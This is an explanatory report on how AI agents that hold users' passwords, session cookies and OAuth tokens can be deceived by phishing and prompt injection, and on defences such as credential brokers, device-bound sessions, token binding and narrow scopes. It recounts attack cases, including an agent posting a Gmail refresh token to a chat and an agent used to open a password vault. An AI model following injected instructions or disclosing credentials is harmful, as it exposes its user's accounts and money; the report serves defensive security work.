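# What happens when an AI agent holding a user's credentials is socially engineered

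## How agents come to hold a user's authority, and how they are deceived

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions on a user's behalf through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. To act inside the user's accounts, it needs credentials, which are anything a service accepts as proof of authorization, such as a password, a session token, an OAuth token or a cryptographic signature. Social engineering means getting past a safeguard by deceiving the person who operates it, as when a caller poses as the IT department to get an employee's password. Attackers can deceive an agent in much the same way through the emails, web pages and documents it reads. If the deception works, what they gain depends on which credentials the agent holds, in what form and under what limits.

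A language model by itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text is turned into action. The software around the model gives it a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a structured call to one of them, and the software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model uses to work out its next step. A bank or mail provider will carry out a call on a private account only if the call comes with a credential. In an ordinary application, a person clicks a button and the service checks whether that person is allowed to take that specific action. With an agent, several rounds of planning and reading can take place between the user's request and the call that reaches the service. In that case, a valid credential shows that the agent has access, but not whether the user wanted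 this action.

Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 such tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. A growing share of these tools take actions.

### Consumer agents and the forms of authority they hold

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Six weeks later, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use, he said. More than a quarter of users shopped with Muse, and their average purchase was over $200. Many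 users also connected it to their email and calendars. These figures are Meta's own, but even if they are much too high, a great many agents are spending money from their users' accounts.

OpenAI's rival product is the Dot, an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Dots, at first available only on a $100-a-month plan, opened to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2. They browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises, among other chores, catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) noted that Dots can now also sign in to websites with passwords the user has saved in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password, a commercial one.

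An agent of this kind can hold its user's authority in four forms. The first is a stored password, which the agent or software working alongside it keeps and enters at the login page. The second is a session token, a value, usually a browser cookie, that shows a service the user has already logged in. Anyone who controls a signed-in browser can use its session token. The third is an OAuth token, which a service issues to a piece of software so that the software can act for a user without the user's password. Its scopes are labels that specify the kinds of action it permits. Most people have met OAuth through the consent screen that appears when they connect an app to a Google account. The fourth is delegated signing, which lets an agent produce or trigger cryptographic signatures that authorize payments or other acts for the user.

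In practice one product mixes several of these. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types a password into a secure form that the model cannot see, and the agent then works in the signed-in session, which carries over to later tasks until it expires. So a single login leaves the agent without the password but with a live session. Other designs keep the secret much closer to the model. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's own computer. Where OAuth is unavailable, they found, OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file, and the agent has access to that file. (Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells identity services, including a product for managing agents.)

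### Two ways to deceive an agent

A hypothetical user, Dana, has an agent that sorts her inbox and pays her electricity bill from a bank account holding $8,000. This month's bill is $120. An attacker sends a message forged to look as if it came from the electricity supplier.

The message may use a false pretext, for instance by linking to a page that imitates the supplier's login page. The agent is still pursuing Dana's goal of paying the bill and is mistaken only about whose page it has reached. This is ordinary phishing. As a safeguard against it, OpenAI has a second model check sign-in requests and their destinations for signs of deception before ChatGPT's cloud browser presents the requests to the user.

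Alternatively, the message may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions placed in content an agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker uses these instructions to replace the agent's goal. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight email. One message leads the agent to search the mailbox for bank statements and send them to the attacker. Dana's agent could likewise drop the electricity bill and start forwarding her mail.

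An agent asked only to sort an email may follow instructions in it because a language model does not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. For decades attackers have typed database commands into web forms, and badly written sites have run them. Developers can prevent this by having the program send the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, Dana's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or mark outside text as data, but David C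 objects that these measures impose a distinction the technology does not itself make. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem.

He wrote that in December 2025. A year later, OpenAI still gives a similar warning about Dots in its help pages. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says its defenses reduce, but do not eliminate, the risk that malicious instructions will cause an unwanted action.

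Real attacks often combine pretext and injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering. In its example, an email disguised as routine correspondence about a staff restructuring induced ChatGPT to extract an employee's name and address for submission to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the test runs. OpenAI classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, but the distinction between pretext and injection is still useful because a defense against one may not stop the other. A check on whether each action serves the user's request could catch an agent that starts forwarding bank statements, but it would miss one that pays a forged electricity bill, since Dana did ask it to pay the electricity bill. A filter that searches for hidden instructions will find none on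 a well-made copy of a login page.

### Disclosure, misuse in place and the confused deputy

A deceived agent can harm its user by disclosing the credential itself to the attacker. Kirk and Daly asked an OpenClaw agent for a test Gmail account's OAuth refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens. The agent posted the token in a Telegram chat and then warned that the user should revoke it. An attacker who has a working credential of this kind no longer needs the agent.

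The other outcome is misuse in place, in which the agent keeps the credential and uses it for the attacker. Dana's agent might send her money to a stranger without disclosing her banking password to anyone. 1Password sells a service for agents that it says lets them log in without seeing the user's passwords. This protects the passwords from disclosure, but it does not by itself prevent misuse in place, because the agent can still act in the account after logging in.

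Long before language models, computer scientists had a name for tricking a program into misusing its own authority: the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write to its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the same directory also held the billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

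Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own license over the directory, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The output code was correct until somebody added the license. Tymshare tried a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorize writing to it. To direct output to a file, the user must give the compiler a capability for that file, and a user with no right to the billing records has no capability for them.

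An agent that misuses Dana's credentials is in roughly the same position as the compiler. Whoever wrote the forged message has no authority over her bank account, but the agent does, and the message specifies what to do with it. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. They point out that an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

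It is less clear how well Hardy's remedy would work for language models. David C argues that designers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Capabilities would still limit what an agent can touch, but the model could choose badly among those it has, because it reads the attacker's text together with the user's. David C also relays a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule suits inbox sorting, where a stranger's email should not trigger a payment. It fits the electricity bill poorly, because the genuine bill also arrives from outside and Dana wants her agent to pay it.

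### Measuring the damage

If some deceptions will succeed, designers also have to consider how large the resulting loss could be. David C puts the upper limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so separate systems cap the refunds a customer can receive.

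Security engineers call the extent of such a loss the blast radius. For an agent, it is everything an attacker can access, do and keep after one successful deception, and it has six measures.

| Measure | Definition | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which of the user's accounts the attacker can get into | The electricity account alone, or the mailbox and the bank too |
| Actions | What the attacker can do there | Read mail, write as Dana, pay $120, or move $8,000 |
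| Duration | How long the access lasts if nobody intervenes | One payment, the life of a login, or until Dana changes a password |
| Transferability | Whether the attacker can take the authority away and use it without the agent | A copied password, as against a single instruction the agent carried out |
| Escalation | Whether the access leads to further authority | Password-reset links for other accounts arrive in her mailbox |
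| Reversibility | How much the user can undo afterwards | Dana can restore a deleted message, but cannot make an attacker unread her bank statements |

These measures vary independently. Disclosing a credential mainly increases transferability, and often duration, because the attacker can return at any time. Misuse in place, where the agent itself uses the credential on the attacker's behalf, may rate low on both measures, but a single action can still empty the account.

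Confirmation steps limit what an agent can do alone. Xcelcor reports that a Dot's user must take over personally to transfer money or change a password. ChatGPT's cloud browser requests approval before a payment. Dana would probably be alarmed by a request to approve an $8,000 payment, but she expects a request to approve $120 for electricity in the week the bill is due.

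## What the designs imply for stored passwords and session tokens

To pay the electricity bill, Dana's agent first has to log in to her bank account. On most websites, it logs in as she would, by submitting a password. The site sends back a session token, which the agent uses in place of the password from then on. How websites use these two credentials determines much of what an attacker could gain from either one.

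### What a disclosed password permits

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classes passwords as resistant to neither replay nor phishing. (The document is part of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* that Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues wrote in 2025 for NIST, the US standards institute.) Passwords can be replayed because the user submits the same secret at every login, so anyone who learns it can submit it too, from any computer and any number of times. NIST defines phishing resistance as a login protocol's ability to keep the secret from an impostor without relying on the vigilance of whoever is logging in. Passwords lack this protection, so they depend on the agent's vigilance, which an attacker who has deceived the agent has already got past.

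A disclosed password can also keep working for a long time. NIST tells services to force a password change only when there is evidence of compromise, not on a schedule. If Dana's agent gives her password away and nobody notices, the attacker may be able to use it for years.

A stolen password can also expose accounts the agent had no access to. FIDO Alliance's *DBSC/DPoP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) describes credential stuffing, in which attackers use software to try stolen usernames and passwords on the login pages of other websites. If Dana also uses her bank password at an online shop, the attacker can log in there. Many services ask for the current password before they change a password or recovery address, so an attacker who knows it may be able to lock Dana out of her account.

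A second factor is an additional proof of identity, often a six-digit code from an app or a text message. If Dana's bank requires one, an attacker who has only her password cannot log in. But a fake login page can ask for the code too, and the attacker can pass it to the real bank with her password before it expires. NIST lets services accept a code sent to a user's phone for up to ten minutes, and it does not consider any code typed in by hand phishing-resistant, because an impostor can relay it. The bank's second factor also doesn't protect Dana's account at the shop, which may not require one.

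Sometimes the agent can supply the second factor itself, for example by reading codes that arrive by email. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes a service that fills in app-generated codes along with the password, so one approval from the user releases both.

### Three ways to store a password for an agent

The simplest arrangement puts the password where the model can read it. Dana might type it into the chat, or the agent's software might keep it in a configuration file. Kirk and Daly saw OpenClaw ask for a user's login details through a Telegram bot, where Telegram and anyone else with access to the chat could also read them. Once a password is in the model's context, the text the model works from, it is there with every email and web page the agent reads. The model can then copy it into a web form, a message or the address of a page it opens. 1Password (2026),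 announcing its service for agents, also warns that a copy of a password handed to an agent may remain somewhere the user can no longer control.

A password manager's encryption is little help if an agent can use the manager while it is unlocked. *PerplexedBrowser*, from Zenity Labs (Zenity sells security for AI agents), examined Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, together with 1Password's browser extension. Once a user had unlocked the extension, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to 1Password's website automatically. The agent could open an entry and reveal the password just as the user could, and the researchers used this access to take over a vault. An agent with such access can reach every account in the vault, even if its task is to pay one bill. 1Password responded with settings that disable automatic sign-in and ask before filling a password,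 but Zenity Labs noted that users had to turn them on themselves.

A credential broker is software that stores credentials and uses them for the agent without showing them to the model. In the version 1Password built for Anthropic's Claude, the agent asks for a login to a particular site and can give a short reason. 1Password treats the request as an untrusted claim and shows it to the user with the matching entries. If the user approves, the agent stops reading the page while 1Password's browser extension fills in the password and submits the form. If the login fails, the extension clears the fields before the agent resumes reading. The agent learns only the entry's title, the username, the saved websites and whether the login worked. The approval lasts until the agent's session ends, up to a maximum of nine hours.

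The broker also has to stop the agent from reaching the vault by another route. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that 1Password had therefore introduced a mode that locks the vault when a compatible agent takes control of the browser. The agent can then use only the logins granted for the current task. Users can turn this mode off.

Other companies use similar designs. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that the model behind Chrome's agent has no direct access to stored passwords, and that the agent asks the user before Chrome signs in with one. By October 2026, 1Password was working with the makers of Muse, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. These descriptions all come from the vendors, but the design has a clear advantage over training a model to keep secrets, because a deceived model cannot disclose a password it never received. 1Password lists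 exceptions. An attacker who can already run programs as the user on the same computer may be able to interfere, and after the form is submitted, the website and any script running on the page have the password.

### What domain matching stops

Suppose the forged message links to a copy of the login page of Dana's bank. The attacker can reproduce the logo, layout and wording exactly, but has to serve the page from a different domain, perhaps one with two letters swapped, because the bank controls its own. A broker fills in the password only if the page's domain matches the one saved with it. It doesn't check the page's appearance, so even an exact copy won't get the password, including when the message has fooled the model.

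Passkeys, cryptographic keys that replace passwords, build the same check into the login. NIST explains that under the standard behind them, the secret used depends on the site's authenticated domain name. A lookalike page therefore cannot obtain a response that the real site would accept, even by relaying messages to and from the real site.

The comparison has to be strict. If a broker accepted every address under a parent domain, an attacker who controlled one of those addresses could collect the password. The password also has to be available only through the broker. If the model has a copy in its context, it can type the password into the lookalike page without any comparison.

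The check no longer applies after login, when Dana's agent is on the bank's real website or in her real mailbox, where the attacker's email is one of the messages. 1Password lists this exposure among the risks it accepts. It can outlast the task because a Dot stays signed in afterwards, although Xcelcor notes that the user can end the session early by clearing the cookies.

### How a session token comes to carry the user's full powers

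Web servers handle each request separately. Without some way of linking requests, Dana's bank would have to ask for her password every time she opened a page. A session token solves this problem as follows:

1. Dana, or software acting for her, submits her password and second factor.
2. The bank checks both, generates a long random value and records that it belongs to Dana's session.
3. The bank sends this value to the browser as a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores for that website.
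4. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request to the bank.
5. The bank looks up the value, finds Dana's session and treats the request as hers.

The password and the second factor play no part in the last two steps. NIST's *Session Management* advises that a session inherit the level of assurance of the login that started it. If Dana logged in with two factors, the bank treats later requests in that session as authenticated with both, whoever sends them. NIST also recommends that the cookie contain only an opaque string, such as a session identifier. That string does not list permitted actions, so in the ordinary design the session allows everything Dana can do. An agent that needs to pay $120 can also read old statements and try to add new payees.

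Helme argues in *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that a stolen session cookie can be far more powerful than a stolen password, because the thief does not have to phish the user or defeat the second factor. That is true at the moment of the theft, but the password may be more useful over time, since the cookie works at only one service and eventually expires. A long-lived session can take weeks to expire, as Balliauw notes in *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (2026).

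NIST describes two limits on sessions, one on total length and one on inactivity. An agent can make the inactivity limit useless because any activity resets the timer. If the agent checks an account every hour, the session stays open even if Dana has not looked at it for days. Services ask users to log in again to confirm that they are still present, but when an agent shares the session, activity is no longer evidence of that.

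Whether a deceived agent can disclose the cookie depends on its tools. NIST recommends that websites make session cookies inaccessible to scripts on the page, and an agent that only reads pages and clicks on them would not normally see the cookie, but one that can run commands on the user's computer might. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests, an OpenClaw agent accepted a suggestion to copy cookies into another browser, although it ran into technical problems. For an agent confined to a browser, the greater danger is that it will be tricked into misusing the user's session within that browser.

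### Step-up authentication

The main barrier inside a session is step-up authentication, in which the service requires fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action. Dana's bank might let her session view the balance but require a new code before it sends money to a new payee. In a discussion of stolen cookies on a web-standards mailing list, Walton (2025) asked why a site would not simply require another second factor, such as a one-time code or a press on a hardware key, for a high-value transfer.

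Such a demand stops a deceived agent only if the agent cannot meet it. When the service asks for the current password, an unlocked password manager may fill it in, as happened in Zenity Labs' demonstration. If the service emails a code, an agent with access to the mailbox can read it. If the service requires a press on a hardware key in Dana's pocket, the agent has no way to perform it. NIST calls this property authentication intent. The user has to respond explicitly to each request, which makes it harder for malware on the device, or a deceived agent, to use the authenticator without the user's knowledge.

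Dana still has to understand what she is confirming. NIST no longer accepts a method in which users compare two codes and tap to approve, because it makes them more likely to approve without comparing. Attackers have exploited this by sending so many requests that a user may approve one to make them stop. Finding out how well people judge an agent's approval prompts requires experiments.

The service also decides which actions trigger the demand. A bank has good reason to protect transfers, but an email provider that asked for a code before showing each message would soon lose users. Step-up authentication therefore protects Dana's money better than it protects her email.

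### Binding a session to a device

An ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who holds it. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a draft web standard, would make a stolen cookie much less useful. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain how it works in Google's Chrome. The browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys for the session and keeps the private key in secure hardware that will not export it. The server receives the public key and issues cookies that expire quickly. To get a fresh cookie, the browser must prove that it holds the private key. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but cannot renew it.

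DBSC was only partly deployed in late 2026. Google released it in Chrome for Windows in April and announced in May that it was on by default there for Google accounts (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). In September, Google was still rolling it out to Mac users. Ackerman and colleagues, who work for Google, report a significant reduction in session theft but give no figure.

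Few other websites had adopted DBSC. Report URI, a web-security service, has offered it at every login since September 1. Helme found in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (2026) that 67.7% of the service's active sessions used DBSC, but he warned that its users are mostly security professionals and developers, whose browsers are unlikely to be typical. In November, Zorz reported in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026) that Vercel, a web-hosting platform, was introducing DBSC slowly. Vercel's chief technology officer said that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported it. Helme explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that sessions in other browsers continue with an ordinary cookie.

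A Dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so DBSC would tie the session to one of those machines instead of Dana's laptop. If the machine had no secure key storage, the session would fall back to an ordinary cookie, and Dana might not know.

### Why binding does not stop misuse in place

DBSC defends against malware that copies cookies and uses them on another computer. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), says that DBSC will not prevent temporary access while the attacker is present on the user's device. The private key stays on the device, but any program running as the user can probably still use it to sign. A deceived agent gives an attacker similar access without any malware. When the forged email leads Dana's agent to make a payment, the browser sends a valid cookie and, if necessary, renews it with a valid signature, so the bank correctly concludes that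 the request comes from the browser where the session began.

The same argument applies to any scheme that binds a credential to a key or a device. The binding shows that a request comes from the credential's rightful holder. In misuse in place, the request does come from that holder, but the agent made it for the wrong reason, and proof of possession contains no information about the reason. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the related point that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what the agent will do.

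A key that required the user's touch each time would help, but the protection would come from the touch rather than the binding. Requiring a touch would also be impractical for whole sessions. DBSC's designers considered extending WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, but decided against it partly because WebAuthn expects the user's explicit intent, whereas DBSC has to refresh cookies silently in the background.

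Binding is still worth having because it prevents an attacker from selling the session or returning to it from another computer, so the attacker has to keep deceiving the agent. W3C also expects malware to be easier to detect when it has to act on the user's own device. That benefit may be smaller with agents, since there may be no malware to find and the bank sees only a familiar browser.

### How a mailbox leads to other accounts

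An attacker can sometimes use an agent's access to one signed-in account to get credentials for others, and a mailbox is the best account for this. Suppose the attacker requests a password reset for Dana's account at a shop, and the shop emails her a reset link. If her agent follows instructions in another email to forward that link, the attacker can open it and choose a new password, even though the agent has disclosed neither the old password nor its mailbox session. DBSC on the mailbox would not prevent this, because it binds the session and not the contents of the messages.

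Login codes sent by email are open to the same attack. NIST forbids sending these second-factor codes by email, but the ban does not cover recovery codes, so a service can follow the rules and still let someone with access to the mailbox into the account. A second factor outside the mailbox limits the damage. If the shop also requires a code from Dana's phone, the attacker cannot get in with the new password alone.

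If the shop offers a button such as "Sign in with Google", it relies on Google to confirm who the user is. W3C notes that most such providers do not ask for a password if the user is already logged in, so an agent using Dana's Google session could log in to the shop without a reset email.

### Dana's losses under each form

Suppose Dana's bank sends a code to her phone when someone logs in on a new device or pays a new payee. She uses the same password at a shop that doesn't ask for a code. The table compares an attacker who gets that password with one who can direct her agent while it is signed in to both her bank and her mailbox.

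| Measure | Bank password disclosed | Signed-in sessions misused in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The shop immediately; the bank only with a code from Dana's phone | The bank and the mailbox |
| Actions | Place orders at the shop; at the bank, whatever Dana can do after login | Read statements and mail, write as Dana, pay existing payees |
| Duration | Until Dana changes the password at both sites | While the agent remains deceived and the sessions last |
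| Transferability | High: the attacker can use or sell the password | Low for the sessions, but the attacker can keep forwarded mail |
| Escalation | Other sites where she reused the password | Any account that a message to her mailbox can unlock |
| Reversibility | A new password stops further logins but does not recover money already spent | Dana can end the sessions, but cannot take back mail the attacker has read |

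The phone code largely determines which case is worse for Dana's $8,000. An attacker with the disclosed password could log in to the bank from anywhere unless the bank requires the code. If it does, the password alone gets the attacker only into the shop, while the agent is already logged in to the bank. Step-up authentication then prevents the agent from paying a new payee unless Dana supplies the code. If an attacker copied the bank's session cookie instead, it would bypass the login code and work on another computer until it expired. DBSC would shorten that period, but it would not affect payments made through the agent.

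Dana could protect her bank session by keeping the agent signed out of the bank while it reads her email. She would then have to approve a new login each time a bill was due.

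## What the designs imply for OAuth tokens and their scopes

Dana can also use OAuth to connect her agent to an account without logging it in. The service gives the agent's software its own token, which can allow less access than her password does, and she can cancel it without changing her password. If her mail is in Gmail, the agent fetches messages through Google's programming interface instead of opening web pages in a signed-in browser.

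### From the consent screen to the tokens

Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* sets out the procedure for software on a user's own computer. For Dana's agent it would go as follows:

1. The agent's software opens Dana's browser at a Google address, adding its own ID and the scopes it wants.
2. Google logs Dana in if necessary and shows a consent screen with the software's name and a summary of the access. She can grant one or more of the scopes, or refuse.
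3. Google sends the browser back to the software with an authorization code.
4. The software sends this code to Google and receives an access token and a refresh token.
5. It attaches the access token to each request for mail.
6. When the access token expires, it uses the refresh token to get another. Dana does not have to do anything.

An attacker gains least from stealing the authorization code. Google Cloud's *Token types* says the code lasts ten minutes and works once. Under Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), the thief would normally also need a secret that the software generates for each request. In step 1 the software sends only a hash of the secret, from which nobody can practically recover it. The software sends the secret in step 4.

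The access token lasts an hour. By default it is a bearer token, so a thief can do whatever its scopes permit until it expires.

The refresh token is much more useful to an attacker because it can be used repeatedly to get new access tokens. Google accepts it only with the credentials of the software it belongs to, usually an ID and a secret. A company that runs agents on its own servers can keep the secret there. Google assumes that software on a user's computer cannot keep a secret, so the requirement does little to protect a program like OpenClaw, which disclosed a Gmail refresh token in Kirk and Daly's test.

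*OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, notes that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rules on when refresh tokens expire. Google's refresh tokens generally last until the user withdraws access or another event ends them. Nango, which sells software for connecting applications to outside services, lists several such events in *Google OAuth invalid grant*, including six months without use and, for tokens with Gmail scopes, a password change. A thief can avoid the six-month limit by using the token occasionally.

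Google cancels refresh tokens after seven days if the developer has registered the software as still in testing. That would limit the damage from many home-built agents, but users then have to give consent every week. Nango suggests several fixes, including changing the registration to "Production", which removes the seven-day limit.

### What Gmail's scopes permit

Google lists fourteen scopes for Gmail. Five of them show the range:

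| Scope | What it permits | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | View headers and labels, but not the body of a message | See whom Dana deals with, and read any login code in a subject line |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Read bank statements and password-reset links |
| gmail.send | Send email as Dana | Ask her contacts for money, without seeing their replies |
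| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently | Hold a conversation as Dana and put the evidence in the trash |
| Full access | All of this, and permanent deletion | Destroy her mail |

A token for one of these scopes works only within Gmail, but it can still put accounts elsewhere at risk. An attacker who copies Dana's gmail.readonly token can request a password reset at the shop, read the link in her mailbox and take over her account there, even though the token cannot change anything in Gmail.

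An attacker who has only deceived the agent still needs it to send the link out of the mailbox. The agent cannot forward the link with a gmail.readonly token, but if it also controls a browser, it could open the attacker's web page with the link included in the address. The scope limits what the agent can do in Gmail and has no effect on its other tools.

Some permissions also have effects that outlast the token. For instance, gmail.settings.basic lets software create mail filters. A filter that moves security alerts to the trash would keep working after Dana cancelled the token used to create it.

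Google puts gmail.readonly in its "restricted" class, which has the strictest review requirements, and gmail.send in the less strict "sensitive" class. That ranking makes sense given how much else a person can get into by reading a mailbox. But the review checks the application and its developer, and an honest developer's agent can pass it and later follow instructions in a forged email.

### What scopes leave out

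In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A scope covers only the operator. Suppose Dana wants her agent to pay $120 to her electricity supplier. The bank can ask her whether the agent may make transfers, but if she agrees, the scope also allows a transfer of $8,000 to a stranger. When Sharma and colleagues simulated calls with an altered amount or recipient, a scope-based check let every one through, as the definition implies.

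A bank could define narrower scopes, such as transfers of up to $500. Sharma and colleagues object that the combinations of amounts and recipients multiply quickly, and that some amounts are unknown in advance, as when a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of a balance held at another bank. They also argue that a limit differs from an authorization, since a $500 limit does not make it right for an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

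Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define a way to put such details into an OAuth request. They call it Rich Authorization Requests. Alongside or instead of scopes, the software sends a structured description of what it wants to do. A request for Dana's bill might look like this:

```json
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "120.00"},
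  "creditorName": "Dana's electricity supplier",
  "creditorAccount": {"number": "00112233"}
}]
```

The bank uses these details to ask Dana for consent and links them to the token it issues. Its payment service must then enforce them, so it should refuse to send $8,000 or to pay another account. The bank must also reject a request with a type or field it does not recognize, so that it doesn't grant a permission while ignoring one of the limits.

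The sample does not specify how many payments the token allows, so the bank's rules determine whether the agent could use it to pay $120 twice. The agent's software also fills in the request, so if a forged bill has persuaded the agent to use the attacker's account number, the consent screen will show that number. If Dana doesn't notice that it is wrong, she could still lose $120, though not $8,000.

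Sharma and colleagues think that detailed requests of this kind amount to asking the user to confirm every step, and that users respond by turning on automatic approval. Confirming one electricity bill a month seems bearable, but their objection is stronger for a task with dozens of steps, many involving values the user has never seen.

Support for RFC 9396 seems limited outside banking, where several open-banking schemes already describe payments this way. Google's instructions for desktop software include a parameter for scopes but none for these details. One obstacle is that the software has to find out which types and fields each service accepts. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), an early draft, points out that RFC 9396 provides no way to do this, and proposes a machine-readable description that services could publish. An agent that connects to unfamiliar services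 would need something like this.

### Restricting where a token works and who can use it

A token accepted by several services creates a risk even if the agent behaves perfectly. If Dana's agent uses the same token for her calendar and her contacts, whoever controls the calendar service can present that token to the contacts service. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) addresses this by letting the software specify the service where it intends to use a token. The authorization server, which issues tokens, can then restrict the token to that service, and other services should reject it.

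Audience restriction limits which services will accept a disclosed access token. It helps less when a refresh token is disclosed, because that token remains valid for everything the user originally granted and can be used to get a separate access token for each service. A deceived agent may already hold all those access tokens, so restricting each one may not limit what the agent can be tricked into doing. IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025) notes that RFC 8707 does not require the authorization server to confirm the restriction, so the agent may not know whether it took effect.

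A stolen token is less useful if it is bound to a key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) applies the idea behind DBSC to OAuth. The software keeps a private key and uses it to sign a new proof for each request, covering the request's method, address and time. A thief who has only the token cannot produce this proof.

Google recommends DPoP for desktop software but does not require it. Its version binds only the refresh token to a private key, and access tokens remain bearer tokens. A thief who copied both tokens but not the key would therefore lose access within an hour. Google advises developers to keep the key in hardware that will not export it. If the software stores the key in an ordinary file, an agent that can read the refresh token can probably also read the key and disclose both.

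Mutual TLS achieves a similar result with a certificate, which the software uses to prove its identity when it opens an encrypted connection. The token works only on connections opened with that certificate. Organizations that use Google Cloud can bind their users' access tokens this way, which also closes the one-hour gap.

Key binding mainly reduces transferability, one of the six measures of blast radius. It also reduces duration, because the attacker cannot regain access without the agent. It does not change reach, actions, escalation or reversibility. As with device-bound sessions, a deceived agent can still use the key for the attacker.

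### OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated July 28, describes how the agent's software obtains a token for a server that offers tools. The software first sends a request without a token. The server rejects the request and indicates where to get a token. It should also indicate which scopes the request needs. The software then opens the user's browser for consent and exchanges the resulting authorization code for tokens, using PKCE.

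The Model Context Protocol requires software requesting a token to specify which server the token is for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it received. If Dana's agent uses a mail tool that connects to Gmail, the tool therefore needs its own Google token. Both tokens need narrow scopes, because a mail tool with full access to Gmail is dangerous however limited the agent's token for the tool is.

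The specification's other protections are weaker or absent. It recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum lifetime. It uses bearer tokens, and the standards it lists include neither DPoP nor RFC 9396, although optional extensions can add features. Authorization is optional. Tools that run as programs on the user's computer are supposed to take their credentials from the program's environment instead, where an agent that can run commands may find them.

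Ibrahim and Li (2026) observe in *Overlaying Governance* that the protocol's version of OAuth protects the token exchange better but handles delegation and scoping as before. A token's contents stay fixed once the service has issued it. If Dana's agent opens a suspicious email halfway through a task, its token for the bank still grants the same access.

### Why broad grants remain common

The protocol's own rules are part of the explanation. When a server does not indicate which scopes a request needs, the agent's software should ask for every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that general-purpose software usually lacks the knowledge to choose among a particular server's scopes, so the authorization server and the user must choose. The published list is supposed to contain only the minimum scopes for basic functions, but the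 same document describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. A server that makes this mistake will lead agents to request every scope it offers.

The permissions in a token also tend to grow. If an agent attempts something its token does not cover, the server can refuse and list the missing scopes, and the software then asks the user for more. According to Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, the July version clarifies that the software should keep the scopes it requested earlier when it asks for new ones. Otherwise, an agent could lose a permission it needs in the middle of a long task. But this means a permission the user granted for one errand in March may still be in the token in December.

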